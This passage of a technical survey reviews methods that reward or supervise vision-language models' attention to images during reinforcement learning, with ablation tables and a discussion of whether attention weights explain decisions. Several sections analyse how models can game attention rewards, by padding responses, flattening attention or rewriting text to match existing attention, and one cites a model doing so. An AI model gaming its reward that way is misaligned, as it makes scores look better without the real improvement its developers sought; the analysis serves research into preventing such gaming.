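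*Remember-R1* tests the three rewards by removing one at a time from the training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

| Training | MathVision | MathVista | MMVet | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 52.4 |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 21.1 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 54.8 |
| All rewards except late attention | 24.3 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 56.5 |
| All rewards except keywords | 21.7 | 62.0 | 61.9 | 55.9 |
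| All rewards except region | 21.1 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 55.5 |
| All rewards | 24.7 | 65.5 | 63.4 | 57.6 |

The full method beats outcome-only GRPO by 2.8 points on average. Removing the late-attention reward lowers the score by 3.3 points on MathVista but only 0.4 on MathVision and 0.1 on MMVet. The average drop, 1.1 points, is smaller than the drop from removing either the reward for directing attention to the right region or the reward for naming what is there. The table has no error bars, so this ranking is tentative, but it gives little support to the idea that preventing attention decay matters most.

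The late-attention reward may contribute little partly because it varies little. In Raghu and Pandev's measurements, attention mass on the image fell from 11.5 to 1.5 percent in a typical case. That drop would score 0.90, and a response with no decay would score 1.00. The other two rewards can vary over most of the 0 to 1 range, so they probably account for most of the differences in reward between rollouts.

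### How GRPO magnifies small differences

GRPO scales rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so the effect of an attention reward depends on how much the other rewards vary in that group. *Remember-R1* adds each response's rewards together before this step and uses groups of eight responses.

Suppose all eight rollouts are correct. Four have attention rewards totaling 1.400 each, and the other four have 1.401 each. With 1 added for a correct answer, the totals are 2.400 and 2.401. The mean is 2.4005 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Outcome-only GRPO would give the same advantages to four wrong answers and four right ones. The model therefore learns to avoid four correct responses as strongly as if they were wrong, because of a 0.001 difference that could easily be noise.

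Now suppose four rollouts are right and four are wrong. The standard deviation is about 0.5, so a difference of 0.001 in attention changes an advantage by 0.002, compared with 2 in the group where all were correct. The attention reward therefore has the most influence on questions where correctness no longer separates the rollouts, and these become more common as the model improves.

The same thing happens when all eight answers are wrong. *Remember-R1* gives its attention rewards to wrong answers too, so the model learns to imitate the highest-scoring wrong answer. In a mixed group, a wrong answer can even outrank a right one. For example, a wrong answer with rewards of 0.8 for keywords, 1.0 for late attention and 0.6 for region totals 2.4, while a right answer with 0.2, 0.95 and 0.1, plus 1.0 for correctness, totals 2.25.

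### Rewarding attention where the image matters

The second stage of *Faithful-MR1*, called reinforcing, follows the supervised training of its Focus token. It rewards attention to the image only at the points in a response where the image affects what the model writes. For each rollout, the procedure is:

1. Compute $D_t$, the measure introduced earlier of how much masking the evidence region changes the model's prediction at each token. Tokens with a high $D_t$ count as vision-dependent.
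2. Average the attention to the image over the vision-dependent tokens ($a^{\text{vd}}$) and over the remaining tokens ($a^{\text{other}}$).
3. Give a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and the ratio $g = a^{\text{vd}}/a^{\text{other}}$ is above 2, and otherwise 0.

GRPO then normalises the attention reward separately from the reward for correctness, and combines the two advantages:

$$A = A^{\text{acc}} + \lambda A^{\text{attn}}$$

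The weight $\lambda$ is 0.3 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for the 3-billion-parameter model. If all eight rollouts are correct and four pass the threshold, $A^{\text{acc}}$ is zero and $A^{\text{attn}}$ is ±1, so the final advantages for the 7-billion-parameter model are ±0.3. If only one passes, that rollout gets 0.79 and the others get −0.11. The attention term can still separate equally correct responses, but it affects the advantage much less than correctness usually does.

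Separate advantages limit the problem but don't remove it. Under the threshold, a ratio of 1.99 counts as a failure and 2.01 as a success, so a tiny difference can still produce an advantage of 0.3. It would help to leave out the attention advantage when the underlying scores in a group barely differ, and to divide by a fixed constant instead of the group's standard deviation.

On the seven benchmarks used for the first stage, the attention reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average by 2.1 points, from 49.2 to 51.3, more than three times the gain from the Focus token and its loss. WeMath improved most, by 4.4 points, and HallusionBench hardly changed. The reward's weight, $\lambda$, also matters. On the 3-billion-parameter model, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 raised DynaMath robustness by 1.6 points, while a $\lambda$ of 1 made it worse than with no attention reward.

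The ablation has no version that rewards attention at randomly chosen tokens, so it doesn't show whether the masking step justifies an extra pass per rollout. Because the reward depends on a ratio, a rollout can earn it even when attention to the image falls. Suppose $a^{\text{vd}}$ is 0.06 and $a^{\text{other}}$ is 0.04, which gives a ratio of 1.5 and no reward. If they fall to 0.05 and 0.02, the ratio becomes 2.5 and the rollout gets the reward, although attention to the image is now lower on average for both groups of tokens.

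Padding the response would also raise the ratio. If a response has 100 other tokens averaging 0.04, adding 100 filler tokens that average 0.01 lowers $a^{\text{other}}$ to 0.025. The ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.4 with no change at any token that uses the image. The trained model's responses became shorter, which is some evidence that it didn't pad them. On MathVerse questions that put all the information in the image, its responses averaged 325 tokens, compared with 401 before training.

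### Rewarding attention without checking the answer

Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, take the opposite approach to a reward gate. Their method, SAYO, rewards attention to the target object and a correctly formatted response, but not a correct answer. They describe an earlier method, Reflection-V (2025), as rewarding the reasoning's overall attention to the image. SAYO instead rewards attention to a particular region:

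$$r_v = \tanh\left(\log \frac{a + \varepsilon}{v + \varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the average attention on an image token inside the target box, $v$ is the average over all image tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If we write $x$ for $a/v$ and ignore $\varepsilon$, the reward equals $(x^2-1)/(x^2+1)$. It is 0 when the target gets average attention, 0.6 at twice the average and 0.8 at three times. It then levels off, so extreme concentration adds little reward.

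SAYO computes both averages in the last layer, over only the 30 percent of response tokens at which the model is most uncertain. The idea is that these are the points where consulting the image should matter most. The training data consist of about 16,000 questions about photographs and 4,000 about charts. Ou and colleagues compared the rewards on nine benchmarks, and every trained version also had the format reward:

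| Reward | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.6 | 50.5 |
| Correct answer | 60.9 | 53.3 |
| Attention to the target | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Both | 64.3 | 54.1 |

Qwen scored 3 points higher when trained with the attention reward alone than with the reward for correct answers, and combining the two helped only slightly more. For InternVL, the difference was half a point. Ou and colleagues conclude that these models can already reason well and mainly need to attend to the right parts of the input. This fits the Qwen results, but those results depend heavily on which tokens the reward covers. When it covered all tokens, Qwen's average fell from 64.0 to 60.5. In a separate comparison on six of the benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 52.3. SAYO averaged 57.8 when the reward covered the most uncertain 30 percent of tokens, but only 53.5 when it covered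 20 percent.

SAYO also limited responses to 110 tokens during training. The experiment therefore tests whether the model attends to the right object while writing a short answer, and it provides little evidence about attention decay over thousands of tokens.

### Rewarding a match between attention and text

*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) changes the attention target to match each sentence, instead of using one fixed box for the whole response. Its method, Self-Saliency, splits the reasoning into sentences and keeps those that make an observation about the image, such as "there is a red car on the left." The object detector Grounding DINO finds the objects that each sentence mentions, and the reward depends on whether the model attended to them while writing that sentence.

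For a sentence $s$, let $u$ be the set of image patches inside the detected boxes and $\text{att}_s(p)$ the average attention on patch $p$ while the model wrote the sentence. The score is

$$\phi(s) = \frac{\text{mean of } \text{att}_s(p) \text{ over } u}{\text{maximum of } \text{att}_s(p) \text{ over the image}}$$

The reward averages this score over the observation sentences, with a weight of 0.4. It uses two attention heads in one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, chosen because their scores correlated best with correct answers before training.

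Berger and colleagues tested the method on 25 benchmarks, a wider range than most papers in this area use. All the trained versions below started with the same fine-tuning on worked solutions.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Average of 25 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1 |
| Worked solutions only | 62.7 |
| Then RL without an attention reward | 63.5 |
| Then RL with Self-Saliency | 64.3 |
| Boxes from the question instead of the reasoning | 63.3 |
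| A fixed box in the centre of the image | 63.4 |
| Score divided by the mean instead of the maximum | 63.2 |

Adding the attention reward raises the average score by 0.8 points over the same reinforcement learning without it, and all three altered versions lose that gain. Some scores improved by much more than the uncertainty from question sampling. SalBench, a test of spotting visually obvious oddities, rose from 59.8 to 64.7, with a standard error of about 1 on each score. But HallusionBench fell from 57.1 to 55.7, and the untrained model had scored 63.2. The standard errors don't account for variation between training runs, which could matter for an average gain this small.

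The same experiments included two earlier methods, Saliency-R1 and EASE. Attention weights don't show what a head transfers, so Saliency-R1 traces attention from the answer through the reasoning to the image and weights each step by the value vectors. Its reward measures how much of the result falls inside a box. In this reproduction it averaged 63.6, about the same as training without an attention reward. Berger and colleagues retrained EASE on their own data, and it beat DAPO by 2.5 points on natural-image benchmarks, much as Hu and colleagues had reported, although DAPO itself had fallen slightly below its starting point.

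Papers test models differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scores 69.4 on WeMath in this evaluation, but Ou and colleagues report 52.6 for the same model. Part of SAYO's 12-point gain on that benchmark may therefore come from how they ran or scored the test.

### Have models gamed attention rewards?

A model games an attention reward if it raises the score without using the image any better. The formulas above readily allow this, but the experiments provide only partial evidence that it happens.

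A higher Self-Saliency score could mean that the model attends more to what it describes, or that it describes things it already attends to. In the most informative test, from *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger and colleagues separated these explanations by feeding the same 200 reasoning chains to the model before and after training. In the two rewarded heads, the share of image attention inside the detected boxes was 0.462 both times. Averaged over all heads in the same layer as those two, it rose slightly, from 0.612 to 0.621.

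The writing changed much more. The average response shrank from 230 to 150 tokens, and its sentences referred to larger regions of the image. Berger and colleagues conclude that the model raised its reward mainly by adapting its text to its existing attention. This is a case of the two-styles example from the start of the section occurring in a real model.

Accuracy went up on average, and a preference for statements that a detector can locate may be useful in itself, so this isn't clearly gaming the reward. But a larger box can also raise the score because it is more likely to reach the border of the image. In the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, a patch on the border gets 1.2 times the average attention whatever the question, while a patch in the interior gets 0.92 times.

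Another way to raise $\phi$ is to flatten the attention map. When attention is uniform over the image, its mean equals its maximum, so $\phi$ reaches its highest value of 1 for any box. After training, the two rewarded heads put less attention on the corners of the image, where the peaks had been, and more along the rest of the border. This would raise $\phi$ even if the boxes' share of attention didn't increase. But flattening can't explain the accuracy gain, because rewarding attention to a fixed central box would also have encouraged flattening, and that version did no better than training without an attention reward.

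So far, the argument that the other rewards can be gamed rests only on their formulas. *Remember-R1* plots attention over the course of responses, and the trained model's lead over the untrained one is widest in the middle and late stages. A model that had only learned to look less at the start would show a different pattern. Ou and colleagues find that SAYO attends more than the untrained model to both the target and the whole image, so it didn't raise its ratio by ignoring everything else. But neither comparison holds the text fixed, so changes in what the models write could account for some of the difference.

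### Using attention to assign credit

A program can also use attention, or something like it, to distribute the reward for a correct answer, without rewarding attention itself.

VGPO, from Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, strictly speaking doesn't use attention weights. It scores each response token by the cosine similarity between the token's internal vector and a weighted average of the image tokens' vectors. Near the end of the response, it boosts the highest of these scores to compensate for attention decay. It then multiplies the usual advantage:

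$$A_{i,t} = A_i\,(1 + \psi_{i,t})(1 + \phi_i)$$

The factor $\psi_{i,t}$ is positive if token $t$ scores above the average for its response, and $\phi_i$ is positive if response $i$ has a total score above its group's average. If $\psi_{i,t} = 0.3$ and $\phi_i = 0.2$, an advantage of 1 becomes 1.56.

Multiplying avoids the problem with normalisation, because if all the answers in a group are correct, every $A_i$ is zero and stays zero. But multiplying also turns an advantage of −1 into −1.56, so in a wrong response, training most strongly discourages the tokens most closely tied to the image. If the model described the image correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake, it learns to avoid the correct description. The total score also grows with length because it sums a positive number for every token, so if two responses have the same average score, the longer one gets the larger $\phi_i$.

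With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VGPO averaged 66.6 on six mathematical benchmarks, compared with 63.8 for DAPO and 62.6 for GRPO. On four benchmarks chosen because they depend on vision, VGPO averaged 63.3, DAPO 59.6 and GRPO 58.8. One counting test, on which VGPO scored 95.5 and DAPO 85.5, accounts for 2.5 points of VGPO's 3.7-point lead over DAPO on these four.

*VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses attention weights and adds a correction to the advantage instead of multiplying it. It needs no bounding boxes. Before each update, the program feeds the model the question with the correct answer and records how attention spreads over the image as a reference map. Each token of a rollout then gets a similarity score between 0 and 1, based on how closely its own attention map matches the reference.

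The program turns these scores into corrections that add up to zero within each response. Suppose a response has four tokens with similarities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. Subtracting the mean of 0.7 gives 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. VAttnPO then gives later tokens more weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, the values become 0.10, 0, −0.12 and −0.15. These add up to less than zero, so the program scales down the negative values until the total is zero, which gives 0.10, 0, −0.044 and −0.056. It multiplies these by a strength setting and adds them to the advantage. At a strength of 1, a correct response with an advantage of 1 would have token advantages of 1.10, 1.00, 0.956 and 0.944.

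A response cannot raise its average advantage through its attention, which removes much of the incentive to game the reward. The corrections also keep their original size because they are not divided by a standard deviation. In a wrong response, VAttnPO does the reverse of VGPO and discourages tokens less if their attention matches the reference, which seems more sensible when the error lies elsewhere.

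VAttnPO also has the most thorough controls of the methods in this section. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 168,000 multiple-choice questions and averaged six image benchmarks:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 69.84 |
| GRPO | 70.97 |
| VAttnPO | 73.50 |
| Reference map from a wrong answer | 68.92 |
| Reference map with its image positions shuffled | 70.46 |
| Corrections shuffled among the tokens of a response | 70.86 |
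| Extra weight for later tokens, ignoring attention | 70.84 |
| No extra weight for later tokens | 72.35 |
| No balancing of positive and negative corrections | 70.84 |

The shuffled versions apply similar corrections in the wrong places and do no better than GRPO, so the benefit depends on matching the right tokens to the right parts of the image. Using a wrong answer to make the reference map scores 2 points below GRPO, much like the misplaced boxes in EASE. Giving extra weight to later tokens adds 1.15 points, but only when combined with the attention signal, which gives some support for focusing on late reasoning.

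VAttnPO's gain over GRPO shrinks from 2.53 points to 0.91 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.56 on InternVL3-8B. The gain on other models will probably be closer to these smaller figures. Removing the balancing step eliminates the 2.53-point gain.

### Treating attention as the policy

*Reinforced Attention Learning* falls between a loss and a reward. It uses the ordinary reward for correct, well-formatted answers, but applies the resulting advantage to attention as well as to the text. For each token $t$, let $p_t$ be the current model's attention over all earlier tokens, averaged over the heads of the last layer, and $p_t^{\text{old}}$ the same distribution in the model that wrote the rollout. The method adds the term

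$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\left[A \cdot \mathrm{JSD}(p_t \parallel p_t^{\text{old}})\right]$$

to the training loss. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the answer was good, $A$ is positive and minimising the term keeps attention close to the pattern that produced the answer. If it was bad, $A$ is negative and the term pushes attention away from that pattern. Unlike a reward, this term has a gradient that passes through the attention weights.

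The derivative of the divergence with respect to the attention on token $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2p_t(i)}{p_t(i)+p_t^{\text{old}}(i)}$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal. The term therefore has no effect until something else, such as the policy loss, has moved the model away from the version that wrote the rollouts. After that, it resists changes in attention for successful responses and amplifies them for unsuccessful ones, in whatever direction they happen to go. It doesn't specify a better place to look. It also covers text tokens as well as image tokens, so a correct answer that ignored the image reinforces ignoring it.

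The results fit the idea that the term mainly protects useful attention patterns. The experiments compare *Reinforced Attention Learning* with GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the same training data. *Reinforced Attention Learning* did better on all eight image benchmarks and six of seven video benchmarks. On V*, the untrained model scored 70.7, GRPO 68.6 and *Reinforced Attention Learning* 73.3. On ChartQA, the scores were 84.0, 81.7 and 86.4. GRPO scored below the untrained model on six of the eight image benchmarks, including these two. On V* and ChartQA, nearly half of the 4.7-point advantage over GRPO comes from avoiding that drop.

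## Why attention can change while the answer does not

All the losses and rewards above act on attention weights, but an answer also depends on the value vectors those weights multiply and on everything the model computes afterwards. A head can double its attention to the image and still output the same vector. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how much attention weights reveal about a model's decisions, and this question matters more when training targets the weights directly.

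### What a head passes on

Suppose a head attends to an image token from a red cup and to the word "red," which the model wrote a moment ago. Both carry the same information, so let them have the same value vector, (4, 2). With a weight of 0.2 on the image and 0.8 on the text, the head's output is (4, 2). If training doubles the image's weight to 0.4, the output is still (4, 2).

The values don't have to be identical for this to happen. If $m$ is the weight on the image token, the output is

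$$o = v_{\text{txt}} + m\,(v_{\text{img}} - v_{\text{txt}})$$

so extra attention moves the output only along the difference between the two values. Let $g$ describe how strongly each coordinate of the output pushes the model toward a particular answer. Raising $m$ by $\Delta m$ then changes the support for that answer by about

$$\Delta m\,(v_{\text{img}} - v_{\text{txt}}) \cdot g$$

Now let the image token's value be (9, 2) and suppose the answer depends only on the second coordinate. Doubling the attention on the image token moves the output from (5, 2) to (6, 2), but the support for the answer stays at 2. The answer may also stay the same when its support changes. For example, a model whose confidence in "yes" drops from 90 to 70 percent still answers yes.

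Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, turn this algebra into a measurement. They split each head's output into the part that comes from image tokens and the part that comes from text tokens, then estimate how much the model's support for its current answer would change without one part or the other. For the image part, the estimate is

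$$\sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_j\,(v_j \cdot g)$$

Attention mass depends only on the weights $a_j$. If one patch supports "yes" by 3 units and another opposes it by 3, the image's net effect is zero, and doubling both weights leaves it at zero. If the net effect on the current answer is negative, more attention to the image makes that answer less likely.

Their method for reducing hallucination also shows the reverse, where the answer changes but a head's attention does not. The method identifies heads whose image and text parts push in opposite directions and scales down the text part in some of them. The scaling happens after the head has computed its attention weights, so those weights stay the same, though later layers may attend differently because their inputs have changed. The method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy from 81.4 to 87.7 percent on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions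 about whether an object is in the picture.

### More attention to the image by way of less attention to text

Because the weights sum to 1, the image's share can also rise when nothing about the image has changed. Let $s_j$ be the score of token $j$ before the softmax and $R$ the attention mass on the image. For an image token $j$ and a text token $k$, differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_k} = -a_j a_k$$

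and adding this up over all image tokens gives

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_k} = -R\,a_k$$

Lowering the score of any text token raises the image's attention mass. In the three-token example used to introduce attention, the image token's score was 2, the two text tokens' scores were 1 and 0, and the image's mass was 0.67. If the first text token's score falls to −1 while the image token's score stays at 2, the image's mass rises to 0.84.

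Cheng and colleagues conclude that a higher share of attention on the image may reflect weaker competition from text and not better grounding in the image. The head does now give the image token more weight, multiplying its value by 0.84 instead of 0.67. However, if the text token held an intermediate result, the head now passes on less of it. If the text token held nothing useful, no useful information is lost, but the head is still no better at picking out the relevant part of the image. AVAR's visual attention score can rise in this way because one of the method's losses reduces attention on the system prompt.

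### Attention sinks

The usual explanation for attention sinks, such as the first token in the context, is that a head must put its attention weight somewhere even when no token holds useful information.

Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink, 0.1 to the image and 0.1 to text, and the sink's value vector is close to zero. If the sink's score falls by about 1, the weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Attention to both the image and text has doubled, so the head's output is twice as large but has the same mix of image and text as before.

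Some image patches may act as sinks too. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) darkened the parts of an image that a model attended to least and then asked it the question again. The raw attention maps contained isolated bright patches far from the evidence, so when a patch had more than ten times the attention of every neighbour, they replaced its attention value with the local average. Removing this filter lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 73.4 to 70.9 percent. They attribute the bright patches to a visual resemblance to the real evidence, but sinks would produce the same pattern.

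Sinks inside the image are a particular problem for a loss on total attention. The loss $-\log m$ pushes up each image token's score in proportion to the weight the token already has. If a sink patch has a weight of 0.06 and an evidence patch 0.01, the loss pushes the sink's score up six times as hard. Total attention could therefore rise a lot before the evidence contributes much more. A loss that targets boxes avoids this if the sink lies outside them.

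### Information that has already moved

An attention map shows where one position reads from in one layer. Information from the image may already have reached that position by another path in an earlier layer.

The simplest way for information from the image to reach the answer is through the text the model has already written. In the earlier example of the right triangle, a model that has written down the side lengths no longer needs to attend to the diagram. Its answer still depends on the image, because a different diagram would have changed the lengths it wrote. A loss that returned its attention to the diagram would mostly give it numbers it already has.

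Later tokens can also get visual information from the question's tokens, which can gather it in early layers because the question usually follows the image in the prompt. The Focus token in *Faithful-MR1* is designed to work this way.

Information also survives damage to a single layer. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) set 1,000 randomly chosen coordinates, out of 2,048, to zero in a late layer of PaliGemma-3B. Accuracy on 100 questions fell from 97 to 96 percent. The experiment changed internal vectors, not attention, but it suggests that changing one layer's attention may have little effect if the same information is available elsewhere.

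Even the position of an image token is an imperfect guide to its content, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches before the language model sees them. Kumar, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested this with causal tracing. They began with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. They recorded the score for a clean image and for a noisy copy, then ran the noisy copy again with one patch's internal vector restored from the clean run. The patch's causal contribution is the fraction of the lost score that returns:

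$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

Across 100 examples, this contribution correlated at only 0.062 with how much the patch overlapped the box around the object in question. In six larger models, the correlation ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09.

The overlap measure makes these results look stronger than they are. It divides the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover, so a small patch inside a large box gets a low overlap value. Kumar and colleagues highlight a patch that restored 72 percent of the lost score with an overlap of just 0.049. A patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size would have about the same overlap. Several other influential patches didn't touch the box at all, so some information is probably outside it. But EASE did worse than training without an attention loss when its boxes were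 in the wrong place, which suggests that the patches inside a correct box still contain much of the information the model needs.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first questioned what attention weights reveal while studying text-only models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a passage in both directions and then used an attention layer to weight the output at each word. People often displayed these weights as a heat map of the words responsible for a prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights did identify those words, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

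In a recurrent network tested on movie reviews, attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. The rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of deleting it was about 0.3, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. With a gradient-based measure of importance, it was 0.37. A simpler network that processed each word separately reached about 0.65 on the gradient measure. This is probably because a recurrent network's output at a word such as "waste" already contains information from the words around it, so a weight on that position isn't a weight on that word alone. The same is true of tokens in a transformer.

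"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether a trained model's predictions depended on its attention weights, either by shuffling the weights or by searching for the most different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative review, the original attention fell heavily on "waste." Alternative weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive.

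Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. The search set the weights directly for each review, without using the parameters that normally compute them, so no trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a second possible explanation doesn't make the original one false.

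They then tested whether the attention layer mattered by fixing it to equal weights. This hardly hurt news classification, where the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.964 to 0.960, so the news data could not settle the question. It hurt more when identifying diabetes from hospital notes, where the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without interference. On some data it varied a lot, which made Jain and Wallace's alternatives less surprising.

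Their two remaining tests are directly relevant to attention supervision. In one, they used the attention weights from a trained network in a much simpler model that processed each word separately. On movie reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the trained weights and 0.863 with equal weights. Ordinary attention weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, even outside the network that had learned them.

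In the other, they trained a new network to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible, with the loss

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

Here $\hat y_a$ and $\alpha_a$ are the new network's predictions and attention, $\hat y_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the original's, and TVD (total variation distance) measures how much the predictions differ. On movie reviews with $\lambda = 0.001$, the average divergence between the two networks' attention patterns was 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.693. The new network scored 0.905 and the original scored 0.902. But when the simple model used the new network's attention, it scored only 0.700, well below its score with equal weights.

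Training on attention removed much of the information about word importance from the attention weights without making the network worse at its task. Wiegreffe and Pinter designed their loss to preserve predictions, so their result shows that this can happen, but not that it usually happens with an ordinary attention loss. Ordinary training creates similar pressures, though. When a model already answers a question correctly, the text loss does little to change the answer, while the attention loss still pushes the attention to change. The model can keep both losses low by changing only its attention.

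### Attending to the right place and answering wrongly

Mann and colleagues tested whether an answer is more likely to be right when the attention map is concentrated. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, they measured how widely attention was spread over the image and how many separate clusters it formed. Over 3,090 cases, the correlations of these measures with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001, and both 95 percent intervals were within 0.05 of zero.

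Attention still mattered to the outcome. Masking the 30 percent of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. The reported results don't include a control that masks the same number of other patches, so some of the loss may come from hiding that much of the image.

These results are compatible because concentration depends on the question as well as on how well the model is doing. In about 22 percent of LLaVA's correct answers, attention was scattered, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. In about 15 percent of 100 sampled errors, attention formed a single tight cluster on the right object. The measures also ignore location, so a tight focus on the wrong object counts as concentrated. The near-zero correlations therefore rule out only sharpness as a sign of a correct answer.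 A classifier trained on LLaVA's full attention maps from all 32 layers still scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier trained on the internal vectors of the best layer did so 95.6 percent of the time.

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues used human-drawn boxes to locate the evidence in each image, then compared attention on evidence tokens with attention on the rest of the image. In deeper layers, the evidence received much more attention per token, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. These results are averages, so they don't show how many wrong answers followed this pattern. A minority with very strong attention to the evidence could raise the average for all wrong answers.

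Their darkening method gives some idea of how much useful information the attention contained. Across eight models and four datasets, mostly questions about text in documents and photographs, it raised the share of exactly correct answers by 5.7 points on average. Merely instructing the models to use the visual evidence changed each model's average by less than a point. However, the highlighted regions for the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models came from Qwen2.5-VL's attention, so their gains are not evidence of where they had attended. The other four models used their own attention and gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. Their attention had located the evidence well enough to improve a second attempt, although darkening the background also removes distractions, which would probably help a model that had been confused by them.

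In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for the same failure in written reasoning. Their benchmark has 3,000 pairs of photographs that differ in the colour, position or presence of an object, and a model has to describe the differences. In some examples, the model's attention misses the changed region, while in others it lands on the region but the model still describes the change incorrectly. They illustrate both failures with attention maps but don't count them. GLM-4.5V noticed that a pair differed 92.5 percent of the time but scored only 58.3 percent on whether its reasoning matched the differences. Describing several changes is harder than noticing one, so this gap isn't all due to the model failing to use what it saw.

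Part of the failure may happen in the feed-forward networks, which follow attention in each layer and process every position separately. Attention maps don't show what these networks do. Lv and colleagues compared faithful and unfaithful responses and found that the attention steps altered the model's internal vectors to a similar extent in both, while the feed-forward steps altered them much more in the unfaithful ones. In Mann and colleagues' three models, feed-forward networks accounted for 48 to 82 percent of the update at the layer where visual information most affected the answer. An attention loss can improve the information that reaches these networks, but it doesn't directly train them to process it correctly.

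### When the image's share does predict the answer

In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) tested reliance more directly than counting correct answers does. They showed four open models a photograph and a document that gave a plausible but wrong answer to the question, such as the wrong colour for a bus. A model that chose the document's answer over the one in the photograph had relied on the text.

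They measured the image's share of attention at the last token of the prompt, counting only attention on the image and the text after it. This leaves out the tokens before the image, which often act as attention sinks. The last column of the table gives the probability that a case where the model followed the text had a lower image share than a case where it followed the image, so 0.5 would mean no relationship.

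| Model | Followed the text | Change in image share when the document was wrong | Low share predicts following the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 35% | +1.2 points | 0.69 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 47% | +1.3 points | 0.77 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 62% | +0.6 points | 0.71 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 70% | −0.5 points | 0.77 |

The image's share of attention therefore helps predict which source a model will follow, but it is far from decisive. LLaVA-1.6 attended slightly more to the image when the document was wrong than when it was right, but still followed the document in most cases.

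Basavaraj and Chandel rightly draw no causal conclusion from this. A large, clear object might attract more attention and also be easier to identify, so attention could correlate with the answer without affecting it. Some of the apparent text-following also doesn't depend on the text. They paired items so that the photograph and the document swapped answers, and in 28 to 41 percent of the pairs the model chose the same answer both times, whichever source supported it. The models also answered in a few words, so the results don't show whether attention late in a long response is equally informative.

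### Attention after it becomes a training target

The relationship in the table comes from models trained without an attention loss. In ordinary training, a token's attention score rises only if its value vector helps the model predict the right text, so heads learn to attend to tokens with useful values. Attention mass therefore has some connection with influence, despite the sinks and the indirect paths. An attention loss raises the same scores whether or not the values help. The connection may then weaken or disappear, as it largely did when Wiegreffe and Pinter trained attention away from its original pattern.

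The caution about AVAR's score therefore applies to any method that trains on attention mass, because a rise in attention mass after training isn't independent evidence of reliance. Showing that the trained model needs the patches it attends to isn't enough either. Masking the most attended patches can establish that a model uses something in them, but a model can need a patch just as much at an attention weight of 0.1 as at 0.2. To show that the extra attention made a difference, an experimenter has to change the input and compare how far the answers move with and without the attention loss. The conflict test would work well here. If the image's share of attention rises after training but the model follows a wrong document just as often, the loss has changed the attention map without changing the model's decision.

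## Testing whether supervised attention changed the model's decisions

Papers on attention supervision usually offer higher benchmark scores and better attention maps as evidence. Scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the image, and better maps show at most that the training carried over to new images. For example, Hu and colleagues found that EASE put more attention than GRPO inside the evidence boxes of held-out images, and that its strongest attention landed in a box more often. They note that this doesn't establish that the model needs those regions.

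### Gains that came from the wrong regions too

An earlier generation of methods had both higher scores and better maps, but the two were almost unrelated. In 2019, two methods called HINT and SCR trained models for visual question answering (VQA) to be more sensitive to the image regions that people considered relevant. They supervised gradients instead of attention weights. Gradients measure how much a small change in a region's features would alter the score of an answer. Both methods improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CPv2, a dataset with different answer distributions in training and testing. For instance, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training questions but less common in the test questions, so a model that ignores the image and gives the usual training answer does badly.

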